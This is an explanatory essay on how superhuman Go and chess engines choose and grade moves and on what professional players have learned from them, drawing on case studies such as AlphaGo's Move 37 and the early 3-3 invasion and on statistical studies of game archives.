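# What human players learned from superhuman Go and chess engines

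## How engines choose moves and how they grade human ones

Go and chess engines are computer programs that play Go and chess. The strongest are superhuman, meaning that they reliably beat the best human players when neither side gets a head start. Chess engines passed the best humans in the years after 1997, and Go engines did so in 2016 and 2017. Many of their moves baffled experts at first, and professionals have studied those moves ever since. There is unusually good evidence on whether they learned anything from this study, because players keep move-by-move records of serious games, the archives go back decades, and an engine can grade every recorded move on the same scale. The value of these grades depends on how the engine produces them.

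### Two games too large to calculate

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones stay where they are placed unless the opponent surrounds them, which removes them from the board. Under the scoring rules described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), players get one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround at the end. White moves second and typically receives 7.5 points in compensation, called komi. With 361 intersections on the board, Black therefore needs 185 points to win, which leaves White with 176 plus komi, or 183.5. A win counts the same whatever the margin.

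Chess has 32 pieces on 64 squares. The aim is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that no move can stop. Chess allows draws, unlike Go under the usual komi.

Players of both games prepare the opening, the first phase, at home because the same early positions come up often, and those with a good memory can rely on it there instead of judgement. The opening is short. Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), examined professional Go games from 1950 to 2021 and found that more than half had departed from every earlier game on record before move 10, and 99% had done so by move 21.

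In principle, a perfect player could follow every continuation to the end of the game and work backwards, but chess and Go have far too many continuations for this. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, lists about 35 moves for a typical chess position and about 250 for a typical Go position. Looking just four moves ahead, two by each side, therefore means 1.5 million continuations in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. For a whole Go game of 150 moves, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) estimates the tree of continuations at roughly 10^360, compared with an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Many continuations lead to the same positions, but there are still about 10^170 positions in Go and 10^47 in chess. Checkers has about 10^18, which was just small enough for a research team to prove in 2007 that perfect play ends in a draw.

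Every player, human or machine, has to stop looking ahead at some point and judge the position reached. Engines differ in how they judge positions and which continuations they examine.

### The older chess engines

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions with a formula that people had designed, and the leading chess engines kept to that plan for two decades. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, taking the open-source engine Stockfish as their example. The programmers list features of a position, such as the pieces each side has, their freedom to move, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature φ gets a weight w, and the evaluation is the sum:

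v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

The engine applies its evaluation formula at the end of each line it examines, then works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move (minimax). A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves most of the work. Once one reply shows that a move is worse than an alternative already found, the engine skips the other replies to that move. The rest of the engine's strength comes from speed, and Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second.

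Anyone who disagreed with a chess engine that scored positions by formula could inspect the formula, whose terms chess players already used. The long lines of play behind an evaluation were harder to follow, but the engine still scored the position at the end of each line by adding up those terms. Nobody found a comparable formula for Go, and according to Plaat, Go programs built like chess engines never got beyond amateur level.

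### How an AlphaZero-type engine picks a move

AlphaGo, which the company DeepMind built for Go, replaced the formula with neural networks: functions with millions of adjustable numbers that training sets automatically. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page names the two parts. The policy network proposes likely moves, and the value network estimates who will win. AlphaZero, its successor for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, merges the two into one network with two outputs, but the division of labour is the same. To choose a move, the engine goes through these steps:

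1. The network takes in the position and puts out a probability for each legal move (the policy) and one estimate of the result (the value).
2. The engine starts a playout, a trip down the tree of possible continuations. At each position on the way it takes the move with the highest score under a rule that weighs how well the move has done so far against how little the search has examined it.
3. When the trip reaches a position outside the tree, the engine adds it, and the network's value for it goes into the running average of every move on the path.
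4. After hundreds or thousands of playouts, the engine plays the move that received the most of them.

This is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The rule in step 2, in the version that Wu gives for the open-source Go engine KataGo, is

score = V + 1.1 × P × √(all playouts so far) / (1 + playouts through this move)

where V is the move's average value so far and P its policy probability. Some invented numbers show what the rule does. Suppose the engine has run 100 playouts. Move A has a policy probability of 50%, has received 80 of them and averages 0.10, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). Move B has a probability of 2%, has received one and averages 0.08. A scores about 0.17 and B 0.19, so the next playout goes to B. If B's average holds up under further playouts it can overtake A, and the engine then plays a move that its own policy network had ranked as improbable. Move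 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, to which a network trained on human games gave a chance of 1 in 10,000, is the famous specimen.

The network's numbers come from self-play. At the start they are random, and so are the moves. The engine plays both sides, using the search for each, and after every game training adjusts the network in two directions: the value v moves toward the actual result z, and the policy p moves toward π, the shares of playouts that the search gave to each move. Silver and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

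(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

with a last term that keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ small. A better network makes for a better search, and the better search sets the network better targets. In chess AlphaZero went through 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and it overtook Stockfish after four. In the match that followed it lost none of 100 games, though it examined 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

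The first AlphaGo began by learning from human games, about 30 million moves by Dean's account. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that a version trained without any human games won 100 to 0 against the one that had defeated Lee Sedol. Nothing in its training steered it toward human habits. An engine of this type outputs a move, a number and a likely continuation, but no reasons. The number isn't split into labeled parts such as "king safety", so a player who wants to know why the move is good has to work it out.

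The contrast between the two designs has since narrowed. Stockfish dropped its handcrafted evaluation in 2024 and now judges positions with neural networks alone.

### When players got access

Go players could study a superhuman program's games before they could use such a program to analyze their own. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, point out that DeepMind released AlphaGo's games but never the program. Players could see its moves and debate the reasons for them. Later open-source engines let them enter any position, including one from their own last game, and see candidate moves, a win rate for each, and the engine's reply to any move they would have preferred.

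| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ | Plaat |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul | Google DeepMind |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 | Plaat |
| 18 October 2017 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo Zero | Silver and Hassabis |
| 25 October 2017 | Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, appears | Shin and colleagues, 2020 |
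| December 2017 | DeepMind presents AlphaZero | Silver and colleagues |
| February 2019 | David Wu presents KataGo | Wu |

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the older Go program Leela, created Leela Zero to replicate AlphaGo Zero and give the result to the public. Wu later trained KataGo on fewer than 30 graphics processors for 19 days, and it surpassed a Facebook engine that had been trained on 2,000 of them for about two weeks. Volunteers have kept training KataGo, with more than 106 million games since late 2020, according to the project's site. A free engine this strong also allows researchers to grade millions of old moves.

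### Elo ratings and their blind side

Chess players state their strength in Elo points, after the physicist Arpad Elo, and Go researchers borrow the scale. Only differences count. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Plaat puts a chess beginner at about 800, a middling player at 1600 and a professional at 2400. On DeepMind's Go scale the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol stands at roughly 3,700 and AlphaGo Zero above 5,000. By the formula the older version should win less than one game in a thousand, which fits the score of 100 to 0. A chess 2400 and a Go 2400 have nothing to do with each other, since each number has meaning only among the players who produced it.

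Elo ratings measure players only relative to one another, so they are poorly suited to studying what humans learned. If every professional improved by the same amount after 2016, no rating would change. Detecting a shared improvement requires a standard outside the human pool, such as an engine.

### Win-rate loss and the Decision Quality Index

To grade a human move, a researcher gives the engine the position in which the player had to choose. The engine finds its own best move and estimates the player's chance of winning after it. Then it estimates the same chance after the move the player actually made. With W for these estimates in per cent,

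win-rate loss = W(engine's best move) − W(human's move)

Decision Quality Index (DQI) = 100 − win-rate loss

If the engine rates its best move at 52% and the human's at 48.5%, the loss is 3.5 percentage points and the DQI is 96.5. A player who chooses the engine's best move loses nothing and scores 100. The 2020 paper by Shin and colleagues uses the loss, which it calls the "Human-AI Gap", and grades moves with Leela Zero. The 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues uses the DQI and grades moves with KataGo, using 10,000 simulated game patterns for each of 5.8 million moves.

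A loss of 3.5 points is close to the mean of 3.49 that Shin and colleagues found across 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. The median was 1.68, so a minority of moves with large losses accounts for much of the total. The DQI can make progress look smaller than it is, since a rise from 96.5 to 97.5 cuts the average loss by more than a quarter.

"Win rate" is a misleading name. KataGo's value output was trained to predict who won games that KataGo played against itself, so 52% means roughly that a player would win 52 games in 100 from this position if the engine played both sides, not that humans win that often. The engine may rate a move higher because of a follow-up that neither human player would find, in which case the lower-rated move could be the better practical choice. According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, its "win probability" is a term of convenience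 taken from Go players.

The engine's strength also distorts the win-rate scale. A small lead is nearly decisive between superhuman players, so the win rate quickly approaches 0 or 100 percent, and after that even a large blunder barely changes it. KataGo's documentation gives a related reason for displaying an estimated score beside the win rate: the win rate alone registers only moves that would swing the result at professional level or above. A mismatch in rules can also affect the grades. Shin and colleagues left moves after the 150th out of one comparison because their engine scored the game under Chinese rules and the players had not.

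To check the measure, the researchers compared winners with losers. Winners gave up 3.43 points of win rate per move and losers 3.88, a difference that adds up to about 34 points over 75 moves each. This is weaker support than it seems, because if the engine's estimates are consistent, the player who has given up less is by arithmetic the player the engine has ahead. The result therefore mostly confirms that players who lead at move 150 tend to win. A cheating case in the same paper is more persuasive because a confession established the cheating independently of the measure. A 13-year-old professional later admitted using an engine in an online match in September 2020. Over the first 50 moves, her average loss was 1.02 points in that match, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other games.

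Even so, an engine's grades can be wrong. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna (2024) tested the engine on endgame puzzles for which an exact solver exists and found that it played well but not perfectly, with results that depended on the network and the amount of search. Grades for games after 2017 are also harder to interpret, because the players may have learned their moves from the engines used to grade them.

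### Copying, transfer and explanation

The cheating player's excellent moves involved no learning. Learning after the fact means studying an engine's moves or analysis between games and then playing better without its help. A tactic that every Go beginner meets can illustrate the three levels of this learning.

A player captures a stone by filling all the points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the defender's stones only one way out each turn, so they extend in a zigzag across the board until they reach the edge and are captured. If the defender already has a stone in the path, the chased stones connect to it and escape, leaving the attacker with a wrecked position.

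Suppose a player who has never seen a ladder, a capturing chase in Go, watches an engine start one in a corner position. Copying means starting the chase when that same position comes up again. Transfer means starting it in new positions where it works and holding back where it fails. Explanation means being able to say that the chase works unless a defending stone stands in its path. If there is such a stone on the far side of the board, a player who only copies will remember the corner, start the chase and lose, while one who has learned to transfer the move will hold back. A player who can explain the ladder can also say beforehand that this stone makes the chase fail and that one well away from the path would not.

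Strong players often choose good moves without being able to say why, so they can learn from an engine without being able to explain what they learned. Fluent commentary is easy to produce, so a stated reason counts as an explanation only if the speaker can use it to predict when the move is good in positions they have not looked up.

The evidence for each level differs. Copying should appear as a growing share of moves that match the engine's first choice, especially in the opening. The share alone proves little, because about 40% of the professional moves in the 1950–2021 archive match KataGo's choice, and 66 years of that archive predate AlphaGo. Better evidence is a jump in how often players choose a move after an engine made it available, preferably a move that people used to reject.

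To test whether players can apply what they learned to new positions, a researcher needs good moves in positions the player cannot have memorised. Shin and colleagues propose several ways to find them in old games. One is to grade only moves 21 to 60, because nearly every game is new by then. Another is to grade the reply after an opponent departs from the engine's choices. In their example, Black plays at the point labelled dd and White at pp, both engine choices. Black then plays dp, which is not an engine choice, and White's answer at pd is the move to grade. White may well have studied dp too, since it comes so early in the game, so the test is more convincing when the deviation comes later. They also grade moves that differ from the engine's first choice, though an engine displays several candidates and a player can memorise the second on the list. Experiments avoid these difficulties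 by giving people unfamiliar positions before and after a period of study, with the engine switched off.

Game records can't show whether players can correctly explain a move, because they don't include the players' reasons. To test this, a researcher has to first ask players for their reason, then change the position so that the reason no longer applies, and only then check whether the engine's evaluation changes as it should if the reason is correct.

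## What players say they learned and which engine moves they adopted

For three decades, players have explained their moves in commentary, interviews and books, which give some of the reasons that game archives leave out. These accounts are most useful when they trace how experts came to play a single move that had first baffled them. An early example comes from backgammon.

### A backgammon opening

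Backgammon is a dice game in which two players race 15 pieces each. In the early 1990s, IBM researcher Gerald Tesauro built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself to estimate who would win. After 1.5 million games of self-play, one version lost to the champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. It was about as strong as the best human players, not superhuman, but they changed their openings because of it.

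Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) describes how TD-Gammon changed the way backgammon experts play an opening roll of 4 and 1. Players traditionally used the 1 to slot, which means leaving a single piece on a valuable point near home and hoping to secure it with a second piece next turn. TD-Gammon used the 1 to move one of its two rearmost pieces a step forward, and most experts switched to that. They could check the program's choice with a rollout, playing the position out many times after each candidate move and comparing the results. The choice also made sense in terms they already used, because an opponent hits the slotted piece with 15 of the 36 possible rolls and sends it back 20 steps.

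Players switched by copying, since every backgammon game starts from the same position. The reason for switching was weaker than it looked. Both numbers are the same for an opening roll of 2 and 1, and players largely gave up the slot there too, but stronger programs have since rated it about as good as the alternative.

### Move 37

On 10 March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played the shoulder hit now known as Move 37. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally above an enemy stone to press it toward the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, explaining that the move was so shocking because Go players learn from a very young age to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth, which lets the opponent take a wider strip of territory along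 the side.

A Go player who watched the English broadcast recalls, in the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37*, that the professional commentator Michael Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere because he thought it was an input error. Redmond later called the move "creative" and "unique", according to The Daily Omnivore's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* (2024), and An Younggil, another professional, called it rare and intriguing. Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015 and then advised its developers, was puzzled for about ten seconds before he saw how the stone worked with the ones already on the board. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes. He said afterwards, in a remark that Dean quotes, that he had believed AlphaGo ran on probability calculations, but this move convinced him that it was creative.

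Lucas Baker was explaining the match to his colleagues in DeepMind's London office. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, told Dharna and colleagues that Baker was taken aback, and that everyone spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what AlphaGo's plan might be. "Rationalizing" also describes much of what people said later. AlphaGo won, and move 37 became known as the move that won the game, a claim Silver still repeats. Lee said that evening that he had never felt ahead, according to the Future of Life Institute, whereas An thought that control had changed hands several times. But in the LessWrong discussion, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, says that today's engines estimate that little changed at move 37 or over the next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good.

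People also misread the 1-in-10,000 estimate from the network trained on human games. It measures how far a move departs from human habit, and is a poor guide to how good the move is or how hard it is to understand. Google gave the same odds for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which won him that game.

Wu reports that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, and therefore regards it as an intuitive move for an engine. In ASCII.jp's Japanese article *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？*, a core member of the AlphaGo team argues that the move came from search, not machine intuition. Both can be right, because in 2016 the search had to override a network that favored human-like moves, whereas KataGo's network learned from search results and can suggest the move before any search.

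The usual explanation today is that AlphaGo gave up territory on the side for influence, meaning stones that help in later fights toward the center. But that explanation fits a bad fifth-line shoulder hit as well as a good one. Wu doubts that anyone can explain the choice much better in words, since it depends on how the resulting shapes will work out over the next 50 to 100 moves. If professionals now have a feel for such moves, he thinks they mostly got it from practice with engines and with opponents who had learned from engines. Silver says the idea has become part of Go knowledge. If so, players learned it without a good explanation. They could hardly have just copied the move, because a position 36 moves into a Go game almost never comes up twice. However, the evidence here that players learned the idea comes only from Wu and Silver, who both build Go engines.

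### The early 3-3 invasion

Players often begin with a stone on a star point, four lines in from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges. The invader gets the corner, and the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. The old theory held that on a nearly empty board, the wall was worth far more than the corner. According to Asia Business Daily's *Go's 'SamSam'* (2024), Korean professionals looked down on an early invasion as petty, and teachers forbade their pupils to play it. Beginners played it readily. A contributor to the American Go Association's journal wrote that a strong player who saw it would have laughed and a teacher would have screamed.

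Poker experts had similarly dismissed a good idea. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet many times the money already in the pot. Its co-developer Noam Brown, whom Dharna and colleagues quote, says good players had long ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

AlphaGo reopened the question of whether to invade the 3-3 point early around New Year 2017, when a new version played 60 online games against professionals under the name Master and won them all. Redmond says in the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017) that Master invaded early in only two of them. In *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, Lin (2017) cites invasions at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao.

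AlphaGo also left out the two exchanges that ended the textbook sequence, in which the invader made the corner safe and the defender strengthened the wall. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that this leaves the corner a little less secure, but the defender gets only moderate influence and the invader can finish the sequence later. Lin calls this option a blind spot of the old theory, because everyone who had learned the sequence played the last moves automatically.

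Professionals were trying the invasion in official games by the spring of 2017, including one between Yu Zhiying and Park Yeonghun on 27 March. The general idea at that stage was to let the opponent have a wall, keep the initiative and use it to limit the wall's influence. The Chinese professional Li Zhe then argued, more radically, that the invasion takes away the star-point stone's base (the room near the edge that a group needs to survive), so the invader can attack the wall. On 27 April he invaded at move 7 against Li Xuanhao and, in Lin's judgement, came out of the opening ahead. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, used the invasion in almost every official game over the following weeks, once at move 6. He went on a winning streak, though a player of his strength would have won many of those games anyway.

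Li's reason deserves more trust than the talk about move 37, because he acted on it before he could know that AlphaGo would play the same way. The Master games had shown the invasion at moves 19 and 29. If its purpose was to take the base from a lone stone, it ought to work even earlier, so Li tried it earlier in a game. After the match with Ke Jie in late May, DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Redmond counted about 40 early invasions in them and found that this version invaded whenever there was no urgent fighting. Li may have had other clues, since Tencent's engine FineArt was already playing professionals online. Even so, his game is evidence of transfer, and his reason comes close to an explanation.

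Players who came after him only had to copy the move. The early 3-3 invasion is probably the most conspicuous change in Go strategy since AlphaGo, according to *The 3-3 Invasion 1* (2021), a lesson for amateurs by resigning in sente. A self-described average player in the LessWrong discussion says that older variations in this corner disappeared "because we have been told they are now bad", and that players at that level lack the skill to follow every nuance.

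Lin credits AlphaGo with being the first, beginners aside, to invade under an unsupported star-point stone. But long before AlphaGo, the Japanese professional Yamabe Toshiro played an early 3-3 invasion at move 12 of a game in the Tengen, a major tournament. Other professionals did not adopt the move then, but AlphaGo's 60 wins gave them a reason to reconsider it.

### AlphaZero's rook's pawns and sacrifices

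Chess players learned from AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. The English players Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan studied more than 2,000 AlphaZero games for their book *Game Changer* (2019) and grouped their findings by theme. One theme is the advance of the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board. Players usually keep the king near a corner behind a row of pawns. AlphaZero often pushed its own rook's pawn on that side until it stood right next to the pawns sheltering the opposing king.

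The advanced pawn takes squares away from the enemy king, and it keeps doing so as pieces leave the board. A king with few squares can be checkmated many moves later, even in a position that otherwise looks quiet. Human players knew the push mainly as the start of a direct attack to break open the king's shelter, but AlphaZero also played it when it had no immediate attack.

Another theme is the long-term sacrifice. Players have always given up a pawn or a piece when they could calculate that they would win it back or give checkmate. AlphaZero gave up material without finding such a line, in return for lasting restrictions on the opponent's pieces. Other engines of the time tended to undervalue these sacrifices because their formulas counted the lost material immediately.

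Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero was one of the heroes who had recently influenced him, and that he had become a very different player in style. His results that year were excellent, but he had also just prepared for a title match with a team of helpers and strong computers, so we can't tell from his statement how much AlphaZero contributed. Garry Kasparov wrote in *Science* in 2018 that he was pleased to see AlphaZero play dynamically, much as he had himself. Other human players had also used similar ideas earlier. Bent Larsen, one of the strongest players of the 1960s, was known for pushing his rook's pawns.

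Of the cases here, the pawn advance is the closest to being fully explained. Sadler and Regan explain what the pawn does, and readers can test their explanation with an engine. If they are right, the push should lose much of its value when the enemy king is on the other side of the board, or when the opponent can strike back in the center before the pawn arrives. Carlsen spoke of his style rather than particular positions, which suggests that he applied what he learned to new positions. Counts from the game archives would show how widely grandmasters adopted the push.

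### Strange moves that were mistakes

People retell the engine moves that worked, but AlphaGo also made mistakes. In the fourth game in Seoul, after Lee's move 78, it played another run of odd-looking moves, which the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), recalls as elementary errors, and it resigned. Not every baffling move in the match had a deep plan behind it. The version that had beaten Fan Hui five months earlier also made mistakes, and Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* adds that it chose solid extensions that current engines rate as inefficient. Idiomdrottning, a blogger who is enthusiastic about the 3-3 discovery, thinks many of AlphaGo's other insights did not hold up.

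Baker and Fan chose their examples of AlphaGo's innovations for DeepMind's own website. One is a new line in the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complex corner sequence. Their evidence that the line suits humans is a single tournament game that Kim Jiseok won with it. Estimating how often a strange engine move turns out to be useful to people would require a list of all the moves that professionals tried, including the ones they dropped, and the players' stories don't provide one.

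In at least one case, experts clearly invented a reason for an engine's move. In the first game of the 1997 chess match, a bug made Deep Blue pick a move at random. Murray Campbell, one of the program's builders, later told the writer Nate Silver that Kasparov, then world champion, and his helpers had searched for the logic behind the move and concluded that Deep Blue had seen extraordinarily far ahead. Fan Hui may have understood move 37 in his ten seconds with it, or he may also have invented a reason for it, and we can't tell which from his account alone.

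### Playing moves without knowing why

Many professionals say they use engine moves they do not understand. Michelle Kim interviewed several of them for a feature in *MIT Technology Review*, which Griffin (2026) reposted as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, spends most of his waking hours before a match with KataGo and keeps asking himself why it chose a move. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female players, had to abandon what she had learned growing up because the intuition she had built over years "turned out to be wrong". She now plays by gut feeling instead of reasoning through each move. Neither player understands all of the engine's choices. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, says that top players can emulate the engines but have not yet deduced the general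 principles behind their moves.

Kim Chae-young's gut feeling would still count as transfer if it works in unfamiliar positions. A commenter on Karlsson's blog points out that such a feeling is hard to develop from single moves, because a slight change in the surrounding position can change the best move. Seeing the engine's follow-up sequences helps more.

Memorizing an engine's openings is copying, and it works until the opponent plays a move the player hasn't prepared for. In his handicap match against KataGo in July 2026, Shin got through one of the most complicated corner sequences in Go because he had memorized KataGo's own answers, the Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *go lives*. In another game, according to the Yangcheng Evening News, Shin complained that KataGo's unexpected third move had made all his preparation useless.

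Morse is less pessimistic than Nam about principles and says engines have taught players that they can break off any standard sequence, at any point, if the rest of the board justifies it. One example is the 3-3 invasion without its last exchanges. Players can state this general principle, but it doesn't tell them when to break off a sequence, and engines are so strong in the opening because they judge that well.

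Some players understand why a move works and still won't play it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the strategy board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues about Diplodocus, a program that opened as Germany with a fleet and left its land border weak. He explained that this worked because most opponents did not see a naval Germany as a threat, so they didn't attack. He suspects that he would score better on average with the same opening, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could have done well in. He has adopted a milder tactic of heading for areas that are easy to defend when under attack, instead of guarding his home territory.

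Not everyone who changed their play is happy about it. Ke Jie said in 2021 that watching the same openings over and over was tiring and painful. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, learned Go as an art and says that moves copied from an answer key are no longer art. But he also wrote in a 2024 piece for Google, *8 years later*, that students can learn far more from games played by AI. The two statements are compatible, but they show how much a player's tone depends on the venue.

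Fan Hui may have become stronger by playing AlphaGo in private, since his world ranking rose from 633rd into the 300s during those months, but any opponent of that strength might have helped him as much. In *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, Jang (장, 2026) reports a September 2026 conversation in which Lee called the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo one of "heaven and earth". Lee said that he would now need handicap stones to play Shin, and attributed the gap to the enormous progress of AI. He estimated that a player who understands three out of ten engine moves can be among the top-ranked.

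Lee was comparing himself, at 43 and seven years after he stopped competing, with Shin, the best active player in the world. Shin would probably beat him by a good margin even if engines had never existed, and the three in ten is a guess. Lee also said that after years of study professionals have begun to play a distinctly human Go again. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) gives this some support, finding that engines avoid early contact with enemy stones while humans, especially since 2016, seek it out. But other serious players doubt that engines have made people much better. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who regularly reviews games with AI, concludes from the archive of professional games that the effect on human performance has been minimal.

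## Professional Go games before and after AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that professionals now play better. TuesdayBornWhale later found a minimal effect in the same data. Both accept the numbers but disagree about how much of the gain comes from memorization and how much the opening of a Go game matters.

### Seventy-one years of openings

Shin and colleagues took the professional games from 1950 to 2021 in Games of Go on Disk (GoGoD), a commercial collection of game records. They kept only the first 60 moves of each game because the 2020 paper by Shin and colleagues had found that players improved mainly in those moves. A game played to the end lasts about 240 moves. This left 5,857,513 moves from roughly 98,000 games. They used KataGo to score each move on the Decision Quality Index (DQI), which is 100 minus the win-rate loss in percentage points.

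The researchers took each player's median DQI for each year, then estimated how far each year was above or below 1950, accounting for consistent differences in skill between players. The trend line is nearly flat until 2016, which surprised them, and then rises. According to a newspaper report translated by Knotwilg in *AI makes humans better*, the yearly values were between −0.2 and 0.2 points through 2015 and averaged about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. A monthly trend line turns upward at the same time.

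Because the analysis allows for differences between players, the line shows only how the same people's play changed from year to year. The line would have been just as flat if each generation had arrived stronger than the last and then stayed at its level, so it doesn't prove that the standard of Go failed to improve for 66 years. The allowance makes the rise after 2016 more convincing, because better newcomers replacing weaker veterans can't explain it. People who were already professionals began to play openings that KataGo rates more highly.

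*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises an analysis by a second team, the business-school researcher Sukwoong Choi and co-authors. Choi's team found that move quality held steady until early 2017, rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in under two years. The gain is larger than in the 2023 paper, but the timing agrees.

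Some popular accounts made claims that the data did not support. The essayist Karlsson originally wrote that after a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest players before AI. He had mistaken the narrow band around the trend line, which shows the uncertainty of the average, for the spread of players. He later added a correction. The average rose, but the graph does not show how the gain was distributed.

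### Novel moves nearly caught up

A game's novel move is the first one that creates a sequence of moves not found in the archive. The Novelty Index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game whose novel move is move 10 scores 50. As the archive grew over the decades, new games took more moves to become unique, which pushed the index down. The index rose sharply after the engines arrived, which means that professionals began to depart from known sequences earlier.

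To connect novelty with quality, Shin and colleagues fitted an equation to all the moves:

DQI = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × (After × Novel) + player + move number

"After" is 1 for moves made after the advent of superhuman engines and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for a novel move and 0 for any other. The last two terms absorb the differences between players and between, say, move 8 and move 45. If an ordinary move from before the engines counts as zero, the equation gives these averages:

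| | Before engines | After engines | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |

Before the engines, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they were 0.09 points worse. The interaction term in the regression, which measures this reduction in the gap, was 0.515. It stayed the same in a second version that compared moves only with others from the same month.

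The paper's title credits engines with improving human decisions "by increasing novelty", but the regression supports this less than it seems to. Each game has one novel move among the 60 analyzed, so novel moves make up under 2% of the sample. They improved more than ordinary moves did, but they account for only about 3% of the average improvement. Novelty might still help indirectly, if an early departure leads to positions that people handle better, but the regression doesn't test for that. The paper lists as an open question whether engines raised novelty and thereby raised decision quality.

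Engine feedback is a plausible reason why the penalty for novelty shrank, as a player called jeromie suggests in the discussion that Knotwilg started. Before engines, someone who tried a new idea and lost could not easily tell whether the idea or the follow-up was bad. An engine can show that the idea was sound even in a lost game, so players can experiment more freely in practice. They can also drop the failures before a tournament, so the new moves that reach the archive will be better. Knotwilg, an amateur, doubts that this explains their own progress, and credits frequent analysis of personal bad habits, which produced rules of thumb such as avoiding slow connections and putting pressure on large groups.

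### Five tests of memorisation

Memorising engine moves could explain both why professionals played better moves and why their novel moves came earlier. Shin and colleagues tested this hypothesis in five ways.

They first removed every move that matched KataGo's own choice, about 40% of the total, and redrew the trend from the rest. The rise after 2016 was still there, so players did not earn their better grades only by choosing the engine's favourite move more often. (Karlsson presents the 40% as a share of the improvement, but it is a share of all the moves since 1950.)

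This does not show that players choose better on their own, because memorisation also changes which moves differ from the engine's choice. Suppose a player makes ten moves, four of which match the engine's. Of the other six, five lose 1 point each and one, a bad habit, loses 7, so the six lose 2 points on average. The player then memorises the engine's move for the position where the bad habit occurs. Now five moves match, and the five that differ lose 1 point on average, half as much as before, though the player has memorised only one move and chooses no better anywhere else. The moves that differ can also include memorised alternatives to the engine's first choice. TuesdayBornWhale says that the opening almost always offers more than ten moves that engines and people rate about equally, and that strong players more or less know which they are.

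The quality of play rose from move 21 to move 50 as well as in the first 20 moves. Nearly every game is new by then, so players can't be repeating a whole game from memory.

TuesdayBornWhale replies that Go players don't memorise whole games. They memorise joseki, standard sequences for a single corner, and early in the game the corners are too far apart to affect one another much. One of the critic's own practice games reached a position at move 7 that was not in a database of 80,000 games, yet through move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for the local position. TuesdayBornWhale estimates that a typical tournament game has five to ten real decisions before move 60. This is one player's testimony, but it describes how professionals could pass the move-21 test with memory alone.

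Players' replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's choices had also improved, so players must have learned more than the main line. They could still have memorized these replies, because a well-prepared player has probably studied the ten or so reasonable alternatives.

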